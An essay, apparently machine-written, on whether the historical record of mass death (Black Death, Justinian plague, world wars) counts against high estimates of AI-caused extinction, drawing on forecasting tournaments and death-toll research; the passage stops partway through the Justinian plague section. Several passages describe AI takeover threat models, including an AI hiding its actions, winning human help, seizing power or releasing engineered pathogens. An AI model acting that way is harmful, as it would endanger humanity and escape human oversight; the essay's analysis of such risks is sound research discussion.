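# The historical record of mass death as an argument against high probabilities of AI extinction

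## What is the argument, and what would it have to show?

Some researchers who build or study artificial intelligence put the chance that it will kill every human being at 10% or more. A common objection is that wars, plagues and famines have killed enormous numbers of people, but none in recorded history came near to killing everyone, so a probability that high is not credible. Insurers reason similarly when they use past floods to price flood insurance. Whether this reasoning works for AI depends on which past events resemble an AI catastrophe, and on how much anyone can learn about an unsurvivable disaster from survivable ones.

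Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, replied that no data support such figures, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, likened giving them to making up a number. People who argue from the record of mass death go further, because they think there is evidence against such estimates.

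### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. No event in recorded history has killed more than a modest share of the people then alive. On one estimate the Black Death, the plague pandemic of the fourteenth century, killed about 27%.
2. A catastrophe caused by AI would resemble those events in the respects that determined how many people they killed.
3. If no past case of a certain kind came close to some outcome, the starting probability of that outcome in the next case is far below 10%.
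4. Nothing known about AI in particular is strong enough to lift that starting probability to 10% or more.

Therefore a probability of 10% or more that AI kills everyone is implausible.

Quick statements of the argument jump from the first premise to the conclusion, but most of the dispute concerns the other three. The second premise is especially open to challenge. In *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) concludes that extinction would take events that were either historically very improbable or unprecedented. Sceptics of AI extinction emphasise the improbability, while their critics emphasise the lack of precedent. Both sides accept, to some extent, that the lack of precedent is a difficulty. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports on an eight-week debate between forecasters who doubted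 the danger and specialists who feared it. Alex Lawsen, who took part, pointed out afterwards that both camps considered it important to the worried side's case that past frequencies are harder to use when an event is unprecedented and nobody is sure what to compare it with.

The starting probability determines how demanding the fourth premise is. If it is one in a thousand, raising it to 10% would take evidence about 111 times more likely in a world where AI is going to kill everyone than in a world where it is not. If it is one in a million, the factor is about 111,000. Vasco Grilo, a writer on catastrophic risk, takes the second sort of view. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), he starts from extremely low figures for war and asks for "extraordinary evidence" before anyone gives an AI, biological or nuclear conflict a decent chance of ending the species.

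### The vocabulary

Writers on the subject borrow most of their terms from forecasting and statistics.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death fraction | The deaths an event causes, divided by world population when it began | A war that kills 80 million in a world of 8 billion has a death fraction of 1% |
| 10% catastrophe | An event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | A pandemic that kills 820 million of 8.2 billion people in three years |
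| Extinction | The death of all humans | A pathogen that leaves nobody alive; a 2022 forecasting tournament also counted any fall below 5,000 people |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers | A few hundred thousand survivors whose descendants never rebuild |
| Reference class | The set of past cases to which someone compares a new case | All wars since 1400, for a forecast about the next war |
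| Base rate | How often an outcome occurred in the reference class | Two events in a century: 2% a year |
| Outside view | Forecasting from base rates of similar cases instead of from the details of the case at hand | Expecting a building project to run late because most do, whatever its schedule |
| Prior | The probability held before counting evidence specific to the case | A doctor's estimate that a patient has a rare disease, before the blood test |
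| Power law | A distribution in which the chance of exceeding size x falls as x to the power of minus a, where a is the tail index | With a tail index of 1, events at least ten times as large are a tenth as common |

Steinhardt and Grilo measure different quantities. Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* computes the death fraction of each event, as the table defines it. Grilo uses the annual death fraction, which is the share of humanity that dies in conflict in a single year. A war that kills 3% of humanity over six years has a death fraction of 3% and an average annual death fraction of 0.5%. Grilo's worst year between 1400 and 2000 comes to just under 1%, even after a large upward correction for missing records. That figure is not directly comparable to the 27% for the Black Death, which covers the whole event.

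A power law can be written as P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest size to which the law applies. The tail index a determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Events at least ten times as large are ten times rarer if a is 1 and a hundred times rarer if a is 2. Steinhardt's counts follow a tail index of about 1 for events that took less than a decade and killed at least 1% of humanity. Events at the 1% level occur about twice a century, and those at the 10% level about once in five centuries.

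### Three arguments that pass for one

Ted Sanders, one of two domain experts in the sceptical group that Rosenberg and colleagues assembled, commented that a sceptic can argue, without examining any scenario, that "it's never happened before because it's really hard and rare". That sentence contains three arguments, each of which depends on a different claim.

The simplest version of the argument is that human extinction has never happened, which is evidence of low risk only if the danger was present while people were surviving. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie et al., 2019) quantifies this reasoning for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been one in 14,000 throughout, the chance of surviving that long would be (1 − 1/14,000)^200,000, or less than one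 in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At a yearly risk of one in 87,000, the chance of surviving is about 10%, so that figure is a less certain bound. The method works because these hazards were present the whole time, so it can't put a comparable bound on the risk from advanced AI, which didn't exist during that period.

The political scientist John Mueller offers a variant of the argument, which is that no prediction of doom has ever come true. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) collects failed warnings, including H. G. Wells on the imminent end of "everything we call life" and Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that the world was moving towards a strategic nuclear war. These failures are some reason to distrust people who confidently predict doom. They are relevant to AI only to the extent that today's warnings rest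 on similar reasoning, and several of them predicted a great war or the ruin of European civilization, which are much less severe than human extinction.

A sceptic who argues from the low base rate of very large events can accept that records get broken, because the claim is about how quickly frequency falls as size rises. For this to give a probability of extinction, the historical counts must be roughly right, their pattern must continue far past the largest event observed, and AI must belong in the same reference class as the events counted. The second requirement is a problem because different fits to war deaths give very different answers. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, an earlier post by Grilo, cites the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose power law gives any one war a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as bad as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of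 causing 8 billion deaths. Grilo gives more weight to the most extreme years and gets a yearly risk many orders of magnitude smaller. As for whether AI belongs in the reference class, Grilo responds to the objection that future wars will differ by arguing that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000, and that the frequencies from that whole period still point to a negligible risk.

"Killing everyone is hard" is a claim about means and obstacles, and strictly it doesn't depend on statistics. It holds if every available method of killing would leave survivors who could carry on. The most careful attempt to test it came from three researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), the team's leader, Michael Vermeer, explained that they started with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and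 widely dispersed for any scenario to make AI conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute it.

Vermeer's team judged that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Engineered pathogens came closer to being an extinction threat. A combination of them could probably be made almost 100% lethal, though AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would heat the Earth until no habitable place remained. An AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to win human help and hide what it was doing, and the capacity to keep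 going after society collapsed. Vermeer called causing extinction immensely challenging but said it was "not absurd" to think AI could do it. These findings support the claim that extinction would be hard to cause, but they don't establish that its probability is below 10%, and the team distrusted numerical estimates of this kind anyway.

The three arguments can fail separately. If a plague killed half of humanity next year, the base rate of very large events would need revision, but Vermeer's point about isolated communities would stand. Finding an easy way to reach those communities would undermine that point without changing the historical figures. A low base rate also counts against a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, as well as against extinction, whereas the difficulty of reaching the last survivors would not prevent the smaller catastrophe.

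### Counting the survivors

The gap between the historical record and extinction looks modest when measured by the share of people killed (27% against 100%, a factor of less than four), but much larger when measured by the number left alive. The table applies various losses to a population of 8.2 billion.

| Share killed | Survivors | Population divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 billion | 1.1 |
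| 27% | 6.0 billion | 1.4 |
| 90% | 820 million | 10 |
| 99% | 82 million | 100 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 10,000 |
| 99.99994% | 5,000 | 1.6 million |

A 27% loss, on the scale of the Black Death, divides the population by about 1.4. Getting down to 5,000 people, the threshold in the 2022 tournament, means dividing it by about 1.6 million. That would take 46 such losses in a row, with no births in between.

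Sceptics find this telling because the later divisions should be harder than the early ones. A disease or a war can kill many people by striking where they are crowded together, but the survivors are increasingly people who are remote, well supplied or forewarned. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment humans inhabit. Natural pathogens are further limited because, as Steinhardt explains, one that kills too many of its hosts runs out of hosts to spread to.

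Critics answer that the number of people already dead is a poor measure of how close extinction is. The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objects that conquerors seldom kill most of the people they subdue. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control of the world with a similarly small share of deaths could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace. On this view, the death toll might stay close to zero until after the outcome was settled. The example shows that control can be gained with few deaths, but whether whoever holds control then kills everyone depends on what they want, so critics still need an argument about the aims of AI systems. Sceptics cannot infer those aims from the death tolls of plagues, because plagues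 had none.

At the bottom of the table, the last survivors need not be killed by whatever killed the rest. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* is less optimistic, and suggests that once only tens of thousands of people survive, trouble growing food and random natural shocks start to look sufficient to finish off the remaining groups. If that is right, the population might fall from tens of thousands to fewer than 5,000, or to none, without any further attack. Something would still have to reduce humanity to the tens of thousands first, which means dividing the population by roughly 100,000 or more.

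### When people survive without control

All of this concerns deaths, but many people who worry about AI have a wider range of outcomes in mind. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects defining existential catastrophe as simply human extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues also included unrecoverable collapse, which they defined as a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in a comment that even this broader definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI.

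Greenblatt described several ways in which humanity could lose control of its future but survive. In one, AI systems seize power violently, kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and leave the rest with a tiny share of the world's resources. The historical record is relevant to that case, since the killing alone could exceed any known death fraction. In another, AI systems win legal rights, compete peacefully in the economy and end up owning nearly everything, and nobody dies. The record of mass death has no bearing on this outcome, so a forecaster who wants a base rate for it needs other data. For example, Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, asks what share of resources governments and corporations control compared with individuals.

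## Who uses the argument, and how much does it move their forecasts?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has run two projects in which people who doubted that AI would cause extinction had to estimate the probability and explain their reasoning. Their answers show roughly how much the record of mass death contributes to sceptical forecasts, which is less than one might expect. The best-known individual sceptic who works with war statistics doesn't apply them to AI in general.

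### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The other 89 were experts, some on AI and some on nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They worked in teams through four stages of forecasting and debate. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so on the distant questions the organisers rewarded participants who correctly predicted the others' answers. They also gave prizes for good written reasons.

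*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Both extinction estimates are below 10%, so the typical AI expert in the tournament already held a view consistent with the argument from the historical record. Estimates of 10% or more come from people who are more worried than that.

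Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed anybody's mind, and that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. They warn that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

The expert sample may over-represent people who worry about AI. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. Estimates of small probabilities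 can also depend on how the question is asked. When the Institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question used percentages and 1 in 15 million when it used odds and gave different examples. An Institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested them.

Each team also summarised its members' reasons. One team's summary contains the argument from the record almost word for word, saying that some members thought extinction very improbable even on "the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". The same team argued similarly against a 10% catastrophe. Other teams wrote more about logistics. One described the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people as perhaps the most common argument against extinction, and another noted that uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand,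 twice the tournament's threshold. A third team doubted that an AI would have any reason to hunt down people who posed no threat to it.

Forecasters who gave higher probabilities answered that an advanced AI could develop weapons nobody has thought of yet. They added that it might not need to hunt anyone, because it could kill everyone as a side effect of something else, such as lowering the oxygen content of the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

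### Where the two groups part

Humanity can hardly die out without passing through a 10% catastrophe on the way, unless the decline is so slow that no five-year period is bad enough to count. A forecast of extinction is therefore roughly a product of two factors:

P(extinction) = P(10% catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a 10% catastrophe)

Some past events killed about a tenth of humanity, but none killed everyone. If a sceptic's doubts came mainly from this record, we would expect a fairly ordinary probability of catastrophe and a tiny probability that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, but the median forecasts for AI don't fit this pattern.

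| Forecast for AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction divided by catastrophe | 18% | 25% | 1.4 |

The experts' extinction estimate is about eight times the superforecasters', mostly because the experts think a catastrophe is more likely. Their probability of catastrophe is 5.6 times as high, while their probability that a catastrophe leads to extinction is 1.4 times as high. If the superforecasters had kept their own figure for catastrophe but used the experts' 25% for the step from catastrophe to extinction, their extinction estimate would have risen from 0.38% to 0.53%. If they had kept their own 18% for that step but used the experts' 12% for catastrophe, it would have risen to 2.1%, most of the way to the experts' 3%.

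These ratios are rough, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. For example, if three people put catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction at 0.5%, 0.02% and 0.1% respectively, the medians are 2% and 0.1%. The ratio of those medians is 5%, but the first person's ratio is 50% and the other two have ratios of 1%. The table therefore can't show how likely any individual thought the last step was. Even so, the gaps of 5.6 and 1.4 are far enough apart that the ratios could be quite inaccurate without changing the conclusion.

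The historical record does not easily justify the superforecasters' low figure for catastrophe. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* puts the rate of events that kill a tenth of humanity within a decade at 0.2% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the 78 years to 2100 is 1 − 0.998^78, or about 14%. This is between the median superforecaster's 9% and the median expert's 20% for all causes together, and it would be slightly lower if the deaths had to occur within five years, as the tournament required. An expert who gives AI alone 12% is making the bold claim that one new cause will be nearly as dangerous as all the old ones combined, but events of that size have happened before.

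The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, which implies about a 2% chance that such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. For AI, the equivalent figure was 18%, nearly ten times as high. They evidently thought that a nuclear catastrophe would be very unlikely to kill everyone, as both the historical record and the logistics would suggest, but were much less confident of this for AI.

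Over all causes, the groups differ more on the last step, with superforecasters at 11% and experts at 30%. Some of this gap may arise because AI makes up a larger share of the total risk in the experts' forecasts. Even so, the small role of the last step is a finding about the AI forecasts and shouldn't be extended to everything the tournament covered.

### The 2023 collaboration

The Institute then tried to find out why people disagreed. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament, and the organisers expected the concerned participants to give existential catastrophe more than 10%. For eight weeks they read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic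 spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The sceptics' final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2% and the concerned participants' from 2.4% to 55%, so the two ranges did not overlap. The Institute had chosen the participants for their disagreement, so the size of the gap is not evidence of how far apart people are in general.

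Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The two groups' medians were 1% and 32%. They conclude that the groups disagree about more than whether a small number of people would survive. The forecasts largely support this conclusion. Final forecasts of existential catastrophe differ by a factor of about 167 and forecasts of 60% deaths by a factor of 32, which leaves a factor of about five for disagreement about what happens after most people have died. That is a larger share of the disagreement than in the tournament, though existential catastrophe here included an unrecoverable economic collapse, which could happen without that many deaths.

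A loss of 60% is more than double the 27% that the Black Death may have killed, so a sceptic who relied on the historical record could consistently give it a very low probability. The collaboration's numbers are therefore compatible with the argument from the record in a way that the tournament's figures for a 10% loss are not. We have to look at the sceptics' reasons to find out whether they actually relied on that argument.

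The Forecasting Research Institute found that the groups disagreed on four questions: how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing all living humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Past disasters provide some evidence on the last two, because they show people hiding, adapting and organising, but none on the first two.

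The two groups also differed in general outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. A belief in slow change is a kind of outside view, but it isn't the same as the argument from mass death, because someone could hold it without knowing any death tolls.

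The longer forecasts show how much the sceptics' position depended on time. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant 2045. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants 40%, to a group of very bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The 30% isn't an estimate of extinction, since well-being could fall severely without mass death. Still, it suggests that the sceptics didn't think large AI disasters inherently implausible, and one of them described the overall risk as "low at a glance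 but far too high considering the stakes".

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI, which had grown after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one cited a base rate, and it was the rate at which other species went extinct after humans arose rather than the record of human deaths.

The concerned side's reply about base rates, which Lawsen reported, means they have to explain why the future will depart from precedent. Sanders suggested that this is why they rely on long theoretical arguments. But most of the precedents he listed are not death tolls. For example, nobody has yet built an AI with general human-level abilities, very deadly technology has never been cheap and easy to copy, and supply chains have never been automated from end to end. Such precedents stop holding once somebody builds the thing in question,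 but new technology can't change the fraction of people the Black Death killed.

Another reader accepted Sanders's explanation but thought it left the concerned side with a problem, because long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong. The reader added that if such an argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record, that is strong evidence against it. This is a serious point that doesn't depend on data about plagues or wars, though it assumes that the sceptics' forecasting record is relevant to AI.

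### Vasco Grilo and other individual sceptics

Grilo uses the record of war deaths to estimate the risk of extinction from war, but not from AI. His curve fits give a yearly risk of human extinction through war of 6.36 × 10^-14, about one in 16 trillion. In the comments under *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a reader asked whether the same method would justify arguing that AI cannot cause extinction because few people have died in accidents with cars and factory machines. Grilo agreed that this would be a mistake. He wrote that a yearly AI extinction risk as low as his war figure "would not make sense", and that the best reference class for AI is the way species have gone extinct.

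He still maintained that past wars and terrorist attacks are a strong basis for thinking that humans will not go extinct through an AI war or an AI terrorist attack. He regarded natural selection favouring AI systems over people as the greatest danger from AI. But many scenarios involve both natural selection and an attack. If AI systems spread through the economy, acquire most of its resources and then release a pathogen, Grilo's war data apply to the release but not to how the systems became able to carry it out.

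In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), Grilo guessed that the yearly risk of extinction from all causes over the following ten years was 10^-7, or one in ten million. People quote this figure as his estimate for AI, but it is only a ceiling on that estimate at that time. Over the decade, it comes to about one in a million. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) sets Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade beside the views of other prominent AI researchers. Hubinger's figure is more than 100,000 times as high as Grilo's for the decade.

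In his exchange with Colbourn, a campaigner who at the time put the chance of doom at about 90% if AI reached human-level generality, Grilo explained his own estimate of 10^-7 per year. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a yearly risk of one in a million. He then divided by ten because humans had tight control of AI development. The calculation doesn't use deaths from war, plague or famine, so doubling every death toll since 1400 would not change the result. The result would change if humans lost some of their control over AI development, and the division by ten was itself a guess.

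Colbourn also asked whether Grilo thought advanced AI was unlikely to arrive or unlikely to kill everyone. Grilo split his estimate into a 0.1% chance that the world economy would grow by at least 30% in a single year before the end of 2027, and a 0.01% chance of extinction if it did. But he chose those figures to match his total, so they don't support it independently.

The bet is weaker evidence of Grilo's confidence than it looks. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn promised to transfer €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. Grilo calculated that the deal was worthwhile if he could expect 60% of the repayment. Someone who thought extinction by then was 10% or even 30% likely could have accepted the same terms, if they trusted Colbourn to pay. One person who described themselves as concerned about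 AI offered to bet against Colbourn.

The economist Bryan Caplan has made similar bets with Colbourn and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction from AI. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan says he scoffs at the idea. He paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The bets show that Caplan is sceptical, but not which argument persuades him. Mueller cites failed prophecies and Vermeer cites practical obstacles, both of which are separate from the base rate of mass death.

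### How the forecasters have done since

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that, on four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to what actually happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, with a median date of 2035, while the experts had given it 8.6%, with a median date of 2030.

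Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups were also less accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or improbable events that didn't happen. Their success therefore gives a sceptic only limited support for forecasting from the past in general, since a rule that assumes no change will miss any change that does happen.

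The Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risk. This weakens the case for trusting sceptics more on extinction because of their forecasting record, and equally the case for dismissing the superforecasters' extinction figures because they got the Olympiad result wrong.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The clear miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. These forecasters were predicting over a much shorter period than the tournament's participants, which is easier.

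Newer surveys of experts mostly add information about timing. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026), 59 people gave the year by which they saw an even chance of AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025, and the median was 2033. A commenter, titotal, objected that a survey of people at a summit on existential security would miss those who worry about present-day AI but doubt that such a system is imminent, because they would be unlikely to attend. The median is best read as the view of a worried community, and on its own it does not give a probability of extinction.

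If sceptics have underestimated how fast AI improves, their estimates of extinction risk should rise, but how much depends on what their doubts are about. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become. A survey after the tournament suggests that timing plays a smaller role. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. When they were asked to assume that cheap AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, the median chance of extinction rose to 1%. Among the AI experts who answered, it rose from 2% to 6%, so the gap between the groups shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold. The comparison is inexact because the conditional question asked about extinction from any cause, not only AI.

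The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration could raise their forecast for the arrival of powerful AI even less, since they already gave it 90% by 2100. Raising that to certainty would multiply their 0.12% by at most 1.11, if everything else stayed the same. But their other estimates might change too. Their median date for AI displacing humans was 2450, and someone who has repeatedly seen AI advance faster than expected has reason to move that date earlier, along with some of the harm that the sceptics forecast over the next thousand years. Underestimates of AI progress are evidence against the assumption that the world changes slowly, which the low forecasts relied on, but they are not evidence that an advanced AI would want to kill people or could kill all of them.

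## What are the largest shares of humanity killed by a single event?

The claim that no recorded event killed more than a modest share of humanity depends on a handful of death tolls. Most are for events that happened centuries ago, and historians disagree about some of them by a factor of five or more. The 27% figure for the Black Death is at the high end of the range of estimates and is probably too high. A lower figure would strengthen the sceptics' first premise, but nobody knows precisely what the largest share killed by a single recorded event was.

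For *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt wrote a script that collected death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the same work, lists the 17 that killed at least 1% in under ten years. The list contains eight famines, five epidemics and four wars. The table shows the top five, with the range of other estimates in the last column.

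| Event | Dates | Deaths | World population | Death fraction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 122 million | 450 million | 27.2% | 5% to 23% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 39 million | 261 million | 14.9% | 2% to 19% |
| An Lushan rebellion | 755–763 | 13 million | 282 million | 4.6% | 5.6%, or 12.8% on a literal reading of the censuses |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 70 million | 2.27 billion | 3.1% | 2.2% to 4.0% |
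| 1918 influenza | 1918–1920 | 41 million | 1.86 billion | 2.2% | 0.9% to 5.4% |

The other twelve events each killed between 1.0% and 1.7% of humanity. The highest shares were from an epidemic in Mexico in 1545–1548 and a European famine in 1315–1317, and the lowest was from the wars in which the state of Qin unified China.

Steinhardt's toll for each of the three epidemics in the table matches the geometric mean of the lowest and highest available estimates (the square root of the two multiplied together). For the Black Death, √(75 × 200) is 122 million. For the Plague of Justinian, √(15 × 100) is 39 million, and for the 1918 influenza, √(17 × 100) is 41 million. This is a reasonable way to handle a wide range when there is no way to tell which end is more accurate, but it works badly if one end is a mistake, as seems to be the case for the Black Death.

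### The Black Death

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser tried to trace the source of the figure of 200 million deaths, which many academic works repeat. Every chain of citations he could follow to its end led to a 1988 *National Geographic* article about fleas by the photojournalist Nicole Duplaix. Her figure covered several plague pandemics, centuries apart, and she gave no source for it.

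He then made his own estimate. At the low end, a quarter of Europe's 75 million people died, as did a quarter to a third of people in the worst-hit parts of the Middle East and North Africa, and almost nobody died in Asia, for a total of 20.9 million. At the high end, 60% of 80 million Europeans died, as did a third of people in a larger area of the Middle East and North Africa and 15 million people in Asia, for a total of 68 million. The geometric mean of the two totals is 37.7 million, or about 9.7% of the world's population.

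Other careful estimates are close to this. Fabiano (2023), in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, reaches 10% of humanity by adding up deaths by region: a third of Europeans (5.5%), a third of people in the Middle East and North Africa (1.5%), and another 3% if China suffered half as badly as Europe. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a range of 5% to 14% in *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics* (2020, reprinted by CuencaHighLife).

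The plague could have killed 27% of humanity only if losses in Asia were enormous. Even on Muehlhauser's highest figures, about 53 million people died in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. Most of the remaining 69 million deaths in Steinhardt's total of 122 million would have to have been in Asia. Asia held a little over half the world's population, so close to three in ten people there would have died. Muehlhauser found no hard evidence of large death tolls in Asia. Fabiano thinks Asia was probably hit hard, because the plague started there, but he agrees that almost no records exist.

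Higher figures still circulate. *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic* gives 80 million deaths in Europe and at least 25 million in Asia and Africa, which would be 23% of humanity. But 80 million is also Muehlhauser's upper figure for the population of Europe before the plague, so someone may have mistaken the population for the death toll. Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge is quoted by the centre as saying that about once in a thousand years an event kills roughly a third of the human population. This might reflect a similar mistake, since a third is a traditional estimate for Europe alone.

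Estimates of Europe's death toll also vary. Asimov Press reports that the economists Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama calculated an average loss of 38.75% in Western Europe from data on more than a hundred cities, while the historian John Aberth estimates 51–58% for Europe as a whole. Benedictow, in *The Black Death*, estimates that 50 million people died, or 60% of Europeans. If Benedictow is right, Europe's dead alone made up 11% of humanity.

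Recent pollen evidence casts doubt on the highest European figures. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) compares pollen from the century before the plague with pollen from the century after it, using samples from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 modern countries. Growing grain took a lot of labour, so a region that lost half its people should have grown much less of it, and trees should have returned to the abandoned fields. Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. It held steady or rose in much of central and eastern Europe, and in Ireland and parts of Spain and Portugal.

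The older estimates may be too high because historians took figures from well-documented places and applied them elsewhere. Many of those figures come from towns, where crowding probably made the plague worse, but 75–95% of people in every European region lived in the countryside.

Pollen can't give a death toll, however, and Izdebski and colleagues don't offer one. They also had too few sites to analyse central and northern England or the Low Countries. A region could in principle lose many people and keep its fields in use if each survivor farmed more land. The team replies that the area under cultivation did shrink in England when half the population died, even though the rural economy there was unusually adaptable. Their results make a uniform 50% loss across Europe hard to defend, but they are compatible with an average of a third.

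World population in 1346 is uncertain too. Muehlhauser's 9.7% implies a population of about 390 million, whereas Steinhardt uses 450 million, which would make Muehlhauser's death toll 8.4% of humanity. Comparing population series may not be much of a check, because they often share a source. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economist Angus Maddison's widely used estimates for the years before 1500 draw heavily on a single 1978 work by McEvedy and Jones.

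### The Plague of Justinian

Bubonic plague reached the Mediterranean in 541, during the reign of the Byzantine emperor Justinian, and kept returning until about 750. According to *Modeling the Justinianic Plague*, maximalists think the first few years killed between a quarter and half of the Eastern Roman Empire's people, or 15 to 100 million, while their opponents think such figures are greatly exaggerated.

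*The Justinianic Plague* (Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2019) argues that the pandemic was small. It examines written sources, laws, coins, papyri, inscriptions, pollen, ancient DNA and burials, and finds mostly continuity, with no support in any of them for mass mortality on the scale that maximalists claim.

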